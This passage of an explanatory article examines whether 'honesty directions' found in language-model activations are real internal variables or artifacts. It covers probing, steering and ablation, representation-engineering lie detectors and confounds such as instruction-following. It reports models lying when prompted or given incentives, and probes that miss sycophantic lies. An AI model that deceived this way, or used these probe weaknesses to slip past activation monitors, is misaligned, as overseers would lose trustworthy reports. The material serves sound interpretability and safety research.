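# Whether a language model's honesty direction is a real internal variable or an artifact of how it was extracted

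## Reading and changing a model along a direction

As a large language model processes a prompt, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers, which differ fairly regularly between its honest and dishonest responses. An honesty direction is a direction in the space of these lists along which the two kinds of response separate. Researchers can read the direction by measuring how far along it the model's current state lies, and write to it by shifting that state and checking whether the answers change. Both often work, but there is disagreement about what the direction represents. It may be a variable that the model computes and uses to produce its answers. It may instead reflect another property, such as an instruction to play a part, or information that the model holds but never uses, or it may be a product of the examples and the fitting method.

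### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers still describe this process in the terms used by *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. In every layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's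 vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers can speak of distances and directions inside a model. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean something on its own, and a property that the model stores in a simple form may lie along a direction that involves thousands of entries.

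### Measuring a value along a direction

A direction is a vector of length one. The value of an activation *h* along a direction *v* is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

Geometrically, this is how far *h* reaches along *v*.

The simplest way to find a direction needs only averages. Collect activations from honest responses and from dishonest ones, take the mean of each group (μ₊ and μ₋), subtract, and divide by the length of the result:

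θ = μ₊ − μ₋,  v = θ / ‖θ‖

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied this difference of means to true and false statements, such as claims that a certain city is in a certain country. The result is a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones. Many researchers treat truth directions and honesty directions as the same thing, which is questionable because a speaker can honestly say something false.

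Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the honest responses have the mean activation (3, 1) and the dishonest ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives *v* = (1, 0). Along *v*, the honest mean has the value 3 and the dishonest mean the value 1. A new response with the activation *h* = (1.5, 2) has the value 1.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. This is below 2, the midpoint between the two means, so the response falls on the dishonest side. The second entry of *h* doesn't affect the result, whatever it represents, because the second entry of *v* is 0.

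A rule like this is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. Marks and Tegmark turn θ into a probe by passing θ · h through the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Other probes choose the direction differently. Logistic regression, for instance, chooses the one that best fits the training labels. If a probe predicts a property well, the property is decodable from the activations, but later parts of the model may not depend on it.

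Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three honest responses score 3.2, 2.6 and 1.9, and three dishonest ones score 2.2, 1.1 and 0.7. Eight of the nine honest-dishonest pairs are in the right order (the exception is 1.9 against 2.2), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, a perfect probe 1, and a perfectly reversed one 0. AUROC is computed without a threshold, so it doesn't show where to set one.

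### Changing the value

Reading along a direction doesn't change the model's activations, so to find out whether the direction affects the output, a researcher has to change the activation partway through a run and run the later layers on the result. Three such interventions are common in the literature.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Setting α to 2, the gap between the two means, moves the example activation from (1.5, 2) to (3.5, 2). Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so a response that already had the value 3 would end at 5, beyond the values of typical honest responses.

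The effects can be large. Marks and Tegmark had Meta's LLaMA-2 models label statements as TRUE or FALSE, and added the truth direction while the models processed false ones. They measured an effect of 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the intervention closes the whole gap between how the models treat false and true statements. Subtracting the direction from true statements gave 0.97. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software tool for such experiments, repeated both interventions and obtained 0.88 and 0.98.

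Removal, also known as ablation, subtracts whatever the activation has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The example becomes (1.5, 2) − 1.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 2). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both formulas in this form on a direction for refusing requests. After removal, every activation has the same value along *v*, so no probe that reads only this direction can distinguish honest from dishonest activations. That value is zero, which is not necessarily neutral. In the example, zero lies below both means, on the dishonest side. To remove the distinction without pushing the model either way, a researcher would set the value to the midpoint between the means, which gives (2, 2).

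Interchange replaces the value with the one that the model produces on another input. If *s* is the activation on that other input, then, in the form given by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*,

h′ = h + (s · v − h · v)v

If an honest response has activation *s* = (2.8, 0.4), replacing the example activation's value along *v* with that of *s* gives (1.5, 2) + 1.3 × (1, 0) = (2.8, 2). The second entry is still 2 because only the value along *v* was replaced.

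Interchange along a direction is a narrow version of an older technique that swaps whole activations. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, an experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and substitutes it when running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris, that component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Marks and Tegmark similarly swapped activations between two prompts that differed in one word, one placing Chicago in Canada and the other Toronto, and recorded which swaps moved the model from FALSE towards TRUE. Interchange uses a value that the model reached by itself, whereas in steering the experimenter picks the size of the push. The combination of that value with the rest of the activation may still be one that never occurs naturally.

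### The Representation Engineering experiment

Much of the work on honesty directions goes back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which proposed studying networks from the top down, starting from high-level concepts instead of single neurons. Honesty was its main worked example.

Zou and colleagues fitted the direction using only true statements. Each statement appeared twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after the same instruction with "dishonest" in place of "honest". They cut each reply off after every token in turn and recorded the activation at the last remaining token. The idea is that a model has to apply the instruction again at each new token. After "The capital of France is", for example, a model playing a dishonest person should be preparing a different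 next word from one playing an honest person.

They then subtracted the activations within each pair, flipped the signs of half the differences, and ran principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. They flipped the signs because the analysis subtracts the average, which would have removed the component of interest if all the differences had pointed the same way. The first principal component at each layer became that layer's "reading vector", the same for all token positions. This method differs from the difference of means, though both are meant to find the same contrast.

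The reading vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind. For a harder test, Zou and colleagues used scenarios that gave the model a motive to lie but no instruction about honesty. In one scenario, Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, admitted to a teacher that it had copied a friend's homework. In another, it was asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, and it claimed self-defence. The readings for the two replies looked clearly different when plotted by layer and token.

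Zou and colleagues used this to build a lie detector, which sums the negated honesty readings over the middle 20 layers at each token. In one demonstration, the model plays a student with a D- who has secretly thrown out the gradebook and must report a grade that will be taken on trust. At first the model reports the D-. When told that it can't risk a bad grade, it reports a B+, and the detector responds more strongly. The detector also responds to the phrase "say that I did better" in a sentence where the model calls lying tempting but then recommends honesty, which is harder to reconcile with lie detection. Zou and colleagues concluded that the detector picks up activity associated with lying as well as lies, and left a comprehensive evaluation to later research.

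Adding or subtracting the same reading vectors changed what the model said. When asked for a fact about the world, the model named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but with the vectors subtracted it placed the highest mountain in the United States. When a prompt told the model to lie, adding the vectors made it place the mountain in the Himalayas. Zou and colleagues report that this worked in every case they tried, but they don't say how many they tried.

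On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding reading vectors raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion one. Another method reached 47.9% and 54.0% but took more than three times the computation. It runs every input under a pair of contrasting prompts and adds the difference between the resulting activations. The reading vectors in this experiment came from general instruction-following data with requests for a truthful or an untruthful answer. The lie detector used different vectors under the same name, which came from statements by honest and dishonest characters.

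Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting what is false, and honest if it asserts what it believes. They also fitted a separate truth direction by asking models to consider how truthful an answer was, and used it to choose among the TruthfulQA options. With this method, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy was as high as 69.8%, against 29.9% when the model chose in the standard way. They took the gap to show that the model often knew the right answer and gave another, which they called dishonesty. This inference works only if the truth direction tracks what the model believes, and a direction that only tracks which answers look correct would produce the same gap.

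Zou and colleagues also set a standard for this kind of evidence, distinguishing correlation (whether the direction predicts the property), manipulation (whether pushing along it changes behaviour), termination (whether removing it damages performance) and recovery (whether putting it back restores performance). For honesty, they reported correlation and manipulation.

Other researchers quickly adopted the method. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 130 papers. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, applied the same method to models that reason in writing before they answer. They detected deception with 89% accuracy and induced it by steering in 40% of attempts. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the pairs of honest and dishonest instructions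 to train a linear probe, which reached AUROCs above 0.96 on other test sets, according to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026).

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this presupposes that a concept like honesty can have a direction. The general form of that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, and give its claim as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, later found this wording confusing, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) he replaced it with two claims. The first is that composition is addition: if several features are present, the activation contains the sum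 of their vectors. The second is that intensity is scaling: a stronger feature, or one that the model is surer of, contributes a longer vector in the same direction. In symbols,

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where each *w* is the direction of a feature and each *x* its intensity. A feature may need more than one dimension, as the days of the week do if a model arranges them in a circle. What counts for Olah is that features add and scale.

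If honesty is one of these features, the formula explains why the methods above should work. Let *v* be the honesty direction and *x* its intensity. The dot product h · v equals *x* plus a contribution from every other feature whose direction is not at right angles to *v*. When those contributions are negligible, a probe measures *x*, steering adds to *x*, and interchange replaces *x* with its value on another input. Otherwise, the probe's reading combines honesty with other features. Suppose the direction for "this text is in French" has a dot product of 0.3 with *v*, and a French reply has that feature at intensity 4. This raises the honesty reading by 1.2, more than half the gap between the two means in the earlier example, even though the reply is no more honest.

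Researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in stronger and weaker forms. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are represented linearly, and the weak version is only that some are. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version can't be refuted, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports one vector that steers a model towards four unrelated tasks at four different strengths, and therefore advises against building on any general version of the hypothesis.

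Lee and colleagues propose testing the claim for a specified model, layer, feature and set of inputs. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In an early experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it held the current player's stone or the opponent's were 99% accurate. The model did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers tried first. An honesty probe can mislead in the opposite way, by succeeding when the model's own variable is something that merely resembles honesty.

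### Why the dispute matters

Probes began as a way to find out what information a network holds and where. Developers have since turned them into safety monitors that operate while a model runs (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four kinds of lie detector for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

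Reading a value along a direction and measuring the effect of changing it provide evidence for different things. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, the step from the input to a decodable property, from its use, the step from the representation to the output. A probe is evidence only about formation. Suppose a monitor shows a low honesty value while a deployed model tells a customer that a product is in stock. If the model uses the direction to decide whether to say what it believes, the low value is a reason to distrust the reply. If the direction instead tracks instructions to play a dishonest character, the low value reflects something in the prompt, and a model that deceives without such instructions could show a high value. If the model never uses the information, the value may still predict lies while the correlation lasts, but further training could end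 the correlation without changing how often the model lies.

When steering works, it is uncertain how far the effect will generalize. A developer who adds the direction and sees more honest answers on a benchmark has learned that adding it changes answers to questions of that sort. If it acts on the model's own honesty variable, the developer can expect it to work on unfamiliar questions as well. But if it makes the model play an honest character, the benchmark score would not predict what the model does when such a character would not know the answer. Similarly, if it favours answers that sound factual, the score would not predict what the model does when the lie sounds factual too.

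## What it would mean for the direction to be real

Researchers have to decide what would count as a model's own variable before they can find out whether an honesty direction is one. Philosophers face the same problem with brains, where a pattern of activity may represent something or merely accompany it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend using that debate's distinction between a representation's vehicle, which is the internal item that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. For an honesty direction, the vehicle is the value along the direction, and the content is honesty if the direction is named correctly.

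An honesty direction is a real internal variable if it meets three conditions. First, the model's value along the direction varies with the honesty of its responses, including responses unlike those used to extract the direction. Second, later layers compute with this value, so changing it changes what the model goes on to do. Third, they use it as a measure of honesty, so changing it makes the model behave as a more or less honest model would, and this happens at values the model reaches without intervention. The direction is an artifact if it exists because of the data, labels, fitting method or intervention rather than because the model computes with such a variable. None of these conditions requires the model to be conscious of its honesty.

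"Cause" has its interventionist sense here: X causes Y if an intervention that changes X, and affects Y only through X, would change Y.

### Harding's criteria and tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept into experiments on language models. She splits a model at one layer. The layers below turn an input into an activation, and the layers above turn the activation into an output. She then defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of output quality. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

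To test for information, a researcher trains a probe and checks it on held-out inputs. The mutual information between a property *Z* and the activations *h* is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's expected loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees information. If half of all responses are honest, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about honesty.

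Whether the model uses the information is harder to test, because nobody knows how the upper layers read the activation. Harding uses probes as a substitute for those layers. She considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the model's way of reading the property, and suggests using only linear probes that are no bigger than necessary. An intervention counts as removing the information if it makes all of these probes' predictions less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

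Harding illustrates "the expected way" with a model continuing "the man with the children". At first it puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If it loses the information that the subject is singular, it should move towards 50% on each. A move to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also be a worse answer, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had used grammatical number. She suggests deciding how much disturbance of other properties to tolerate by comparing the intervention with random ones that move the activation equally far. By these standards, subtracting a single honesty direction may not remove the information about honesty, since other probes may still find it elsewhere in the activation.

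The test for misrepresentation uses the model's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher pushes the activation towards "noun", again without changing other properties. If the suspicion is right, the model should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

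Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and she expects the evidence for them to come in degrees. She also allows that which of two properties the activations represent may be indeterminate if the two are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them. This could happen with honesty, since most honest statements in ordinary text are also true and plausible.

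### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the information and use criteria but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. Yetman replies that neither can do this alone. A driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but lines up the compass rose backwards will reliably get lost, while one who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else.

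The objection has some force when applied to honesty. A skilful liar needs an accurate record of the truth, so if a deceptive model holds a false belief, correcting it could turn an accidentally true statement into a successful lie. Harding's test checks whether the output improves, and it isn't obvious what an improvement would be here. But Yetman's examples don't count against the weaker requirement that error be possible. Suppose a direction responds to honest replies and also to confident lies. Unless we allow for error, we can't say that it represents honesty and is sometimes wrong, only that it represents whatever it responds to.

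Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. If a map explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, it should also help explain how they get between any other two points in Toronto. On Harding's account, an experiment in which a model labels statements TRUE or FALSE can show only that a direction represents truth for the purpose of labelling. Yetman instead requires that the information enable behaviour related to the feature under varied conditions, and that the state be part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. This is closer to what developers need, because they want a reading to mean the same in a sales chat as in a coding task. Yetman's account is still partly relative, however, because Yetman grants that there is no universal standard for how varied the conditions must be.

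Yetman's account covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, and sets aside states that are supposed to make the world fit them, such as plans. An honesty direction could be either kind: it might record whether the reply so far is honest, or set whether the rest will be. If it is a record, it can be wrong about the reply, but if it is a setting, it can only fail to take effect. Steering along the direction should change the model's honesty if the direction is a setting, but need not if it is a record, just as moving a speedometer's needle doesn't slow the car.

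### Information, usability and use

Some disputes about directions come from different meanings of "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word, and distinguishes three levels. At the level of information, a state represents anything that it reliably varies with. At the level of usability, the information also has to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the system could read. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. A rat in a maze may have easily readable information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food. Researchers commonly test for a usable format with a linear probe. At the level of use, the state has to affect what the system does.

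A direction can be usable even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose that a model's activations have two entries, with honest responses near (3, 1) and dishonest ones near (1, −1), and that the later layers read only the second entry and give the true answer when it is positive. The direction (1, 0) separates the two groups perfectly and concerns something relevant to the task, so it passes at the levels of information and usability. But changing the first entry would not change any answer.

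The difference of means gives another direction here, (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the idle entry with the working one. Steering a dishonest response by 2 along this direction raises the second entry from −1 to about 0.4 and flips the answer, even though it changes the first entry, which the model never uses, by the same amount. Steering along a direction can therefore change the answer even if a large part of that direction has no effect.

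Baker and colleagues argue that the levels suit different kinds of research, and they don't treat use as the only correct one. Usability may be enough for someone who wants to know what a network could do with its information. But the claim that a model's output depends on an internal honesty variable is a claim about use.

### Conditions for something like a belief

Honesty is also more complicated than grammatical number. On the standard philosophical view that Williams and colleagues describe, lying means asserting something false that one doesn't believe. An honesty variable would therefore depend on something in the model that works like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for such a state, each a matter of degree.

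The first is accuracy. Most of the beliefs a researcher decodes should be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer, because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true ones help explain why it performs so well. But the test questions must have settled answers, and on such questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In an earlier study, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even though the probes' training had included some other negated sentences.

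Beliefs should also be coherent. If the direction marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rewording the sentence should not change the result. Otherwise, nobody could say what the model believes. A researcher can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so the direction should not mark both claims as true. But coherence alone doesn't show that the direction represents the model's beliefs, because statements that are true in some imagined world are also coherent.

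Uniformity means that the same way of reading beliefs works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition. A uniform method would let people find out what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't know, where a reading would be most valuable. Uniformity alone is weak evidence that a direction represents belief, because a direction for sentence length might also work equally well on every subject.

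Finally, the state has to guide the model's output in the way a belief would. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should switch from recommending the umbrella to recommending the newspaper. Influence on the output isn't enough, since grammatical number also influences the output. The right kind of influence is hard to specify without knowing the model's goal, because more accurate beliefs would help a truthful model inform people and a deceptive one mislead them.

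A direction that met all four conditions would be a good candidate for a truth direction. For honesty, the model would also need something that relates what this direction represents to the model's replies.

### Hard cases

Baker and colleagues point out that a person's heart rate rises with excitement, so at the level of information it represents excitement. Heart rate also has many effects, such as on blood flow, but these don't depend on its being a sign of excitement. Yetman similarly points out that someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map but not the information on it. Likewise, if removing a direction garbles a model's answers, the model was using the direction for something, though not necessarily for honesty.

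It is less clear whether a retained copy of a fact from the prompt counts as a representation. Suppose a prompt mentions that Anna lives in Oslo and then asks for the capital of Peru. A probe may find Oslo in the activations, but altering that information would probably not stop the model from answering Lima. The same information matters if the prompt asks where Anna lives. On Harding's account, whether it counts as a representation depends on which question the model is asked. On Yetman's, it can count as long as it reliably guides the model's answers about Anna. Similarly, a model told to be dishonest may keep a copy of that instruction and use it. The honesty direction would then pass a test for use, but it would represent what the prompt asked for.

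The best worked example is Othello-GPT, an Othello-playing network that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. In Yetman's account of the study, up to 99.99% of the network's moves were legal. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, 99.98% were still legal, so it could not simply have memorised games. Non-linear probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

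In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider the worry that this decoded board is epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect on what the network does. The network might retain only the list of moves, and the probe might reconstruct the board from that list using rules it learned during its own training. Alternatively, the network might track the board, but the probe might work it out from other information that the network does not use. In both cases the probe would be accurate even though the state it reads has no effect on the network's behavior.

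Interventions resolve this worry. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board. In later work that Yetman describes, Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. So a network that clearly uses a variable may not use it on every input.

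Edits to an honesty direction are much harder to check. The rules of Othello determine the board after every move and which moves would be legal if one square were different, but no such rules determine how honest a reply is or exactly what a more honest model would have said.

### Four ways to be an artifact

A direction can be an artifact in several ways. The simplest is that it fits noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate a few hundred activations by label, even if the labels are random. Such a direction represents nothing, and its accuracy falls to chance on new examples.

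A direction can also do well on new examples because it tracks another property that coincides with the label. Suppose every dishonest reply in the data follows an instruction to be dishonest, and no honest reply does. The labels "dishonest" and "told to be dishonest" then agree on every example, which is called perfect aliasing. More data of the same kind can't show which one the probe has learned; that requires examples where the two labels differ. The direction may still be a real variable in the model, even if "honesty" is the wrong name for it. Yetman points out that information about a correlated property is also indirect information about the original one. But this is true only while the correlation holds, and a lie detector has to work on lies the model wasn't told to tell.

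In other cases the name is right but the model doesn't use the information, as with the direction (1, 0) above. Such a direction could predict honesty on every kind of data, so better test data wouldn't reveal the problem. Intervening on the direction might, but finding no effect isn't conclusive, because the model may have a backup. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and a lightning strike at the same time, when either one alone would have burned it down.

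The remaining kind of artifact does have an effect, but only because the intervention forces the model into an unnatural state. Baker and colleagues see a similar risk in experiments where frogs hunt cardboard worms, since the frogs may rely on different mechanisms when the prey is unnatural. Yetman cites a study in which researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original value, and the model identified itself as the bridge. Yetman takes this kind of result as evidence that the feature plays a mechanistic role. The result suggests that the feature is related to the bridge, but it doesn't show what the feature does at its usual strength. Likewise, if an honesty direction affects the model's behavior only when researchers push it far beyond its usual strength, that effect doesn't show what the direction does in normal use.

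### Three positions on what counts as real

People who agree about every experimental result can still disagree about whether a direction is real. A strong realist holds that a network has a definite internal structure, and that a direction is real if it belongs to that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a good case that the structure exists. A network that succeeds on unseen data must have picked up regularities from its training data, and these exist inside it as computations over learned representations. They argue that there is a unique ideal explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of these computations. On this view, two explanations can predict the same outputs even if only one gets the intermediate steps right.

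*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that Marconato and colleagues proved an "all-or-none" theorem. Under specific conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. A linear honesty variable in one of these models would then be in all of them, so it wouldn't be an accident of one training run. But the theorem doesn't show that honesty is a linear property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assume that a network's variables are directions.

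A use-based realist requires only that the model use the direction as information about honesty, whether or not there is a single correct account of the whole network. Othello-GPT makes this view appealing because the decoded board explains many of the model's moves, and editing the board has the predicted effects. Yetman borrows a more general argument from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. A neural explanation would differ each time, but an explanation based on what the squirrel represents would cover every case. Similarly, an honesty variable could explain why a model misreports a grade, a price and a test result.

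A direction's causal role doesn't settle what it represents, which is a difficulty for this view. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps control how the frog catches prey, but according to Baker and colleagues, they still debate exactly what the region represents.

An instrumentalist asks only whether the direction is useful. A nurse can read a patient's heart rate as a sign of excitement even if nothing in the patient's body uses it that way, and a lie detector could likewise read the direction even if the model doesn't use it to represent honesty. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain-computer interface, which could run on neural activity that accompanies an intended movement without driving any muscle. However, experiments on macaques suggest that the patterns that can control such an interface are largely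 those already well established in the brain, presumably because they already have effects there. Whether a direction is useful to an observer may therefore depend on whether the system itself uses it, more than an instrumentalist would expect.

Williams and colleagues give a deeper argument against strong realism. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, produce coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices. This is a problem only if there is one true way to divide up a network. Biologists manage without one, since they study organs, cells and molecules for different purposes. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They are not pure instrumentalists, because causes still matter to them.

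The three positions differ most clearly when two slightly different directions separate the same responses and steer the model equally well. A strong realist would say that at most one can be the model's own variable, while an instrumentalist would use whichever is more convenient. A use-based realist would say that whether the choice matters depends on whether the later layers respond to the difference.

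## Which property the direction tracks

A direction that the model uses may still track something other than honesty, because honest replies usually differ from dishonest ones in several ways.

### One question under two instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had models label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" True or False. One prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment. Another described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect one. The table shows six properties that an "honesty" label might stand for. Its entries hold if the model knows where Tokyo is and obeys the instruction, and the user expects it to obey. The table also includes a false statement, that Tokyo is in Brazil, for comparison.

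| | Japan, honest instruction | Japan, deceptive instruction | Brazil, honest instruction | Brazil, deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Does the model believe it? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Does the model say what it believes? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Does the instruction ask for honesty? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Does the user expect "True"? | yes | no | no | yes |
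| Is the model about to answer "True"? | yes | no | no | yes |

The rows form three matching pairs, and separating each pair takes a different kind of example. Truth and the model's belief differ when the model is mistaken, honesty and the instruction differ when the model disobeys, and the answer the user expects differs from the one the model is about to give when the model surprises the user.

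Honesty in the strict sense, saying what one believes, depends on whether the answer matches the belief. If belief *b* and the coming answer *a* are each +1 for true and −1 for false, honesty is their product, *ab*. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* has the same sign as *ab* for all four combinations of values, so a linear honesty probe can't work by combining a belief direction with an answer direction. If such a probe works, either the model has already compared the two, or the probe relies on something else that accompanies honesty, such as the instruction.

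### Pulling the properties apart

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used models' misjudgements of their own answers to separate truth from something close to belief. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether their answers were correct. Lu fitted a direction to correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested it on the other, using only right answers the model had rejected and wrong answers it had endorsed. A truth direction should score the right answers higher, but in all eight comparisons the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, even though Lu hadn't used the models' judgements in the fitting. These directions tracked what the model would endorse more than what was correct. But endorsement may also reflect commitment to an answer already given,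 so it isn't a pure measure of belief.

A cleaner measure is hard to find. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says in its ordinary assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. This definition is workable, but Cooney and colleagues warn that different beliefs could produce identical behaviour.

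Von Klinski and colleagues also tested a case where truth and obedience conflict. A model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, an honesty probe built by Zou and colleagues' method had an AUROC of only 0.069 for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so it nearly always scored the obedient wrong answer higher. Bracketing is a minor kind of obedience, but the result is hard to explain if the probe measures only honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on questions where the prompt required a false answer. It scored 1.000, as they expected, because they had designed the training data to separate truth from compliance.

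A direction can also track the wording of a reply instead of its honesty. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama-3.3-70B that all consisted of exactly this sentence. At the middle layer, directions fitted to honest and deceptive role-play separated the two groups no better than random directions. A direction fitted to the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer did separate lies from honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But that direction measures whether the model knows the answer, which indicates a lie only when the model denies knowing it.

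The user's expectations also matter. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes fail on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

### What changes under a deceptive instruction

The models that Long and colleagues tested followed the deceptive instruction to different degrees. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%. Long and colleagues then examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token before the answer. For each layer and instruction, they trained a probe to predict the answer the instruction called for. The probes worked under every instruction, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues took this to mean that the factual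 signal remains and that later layers turn it into a false answer.

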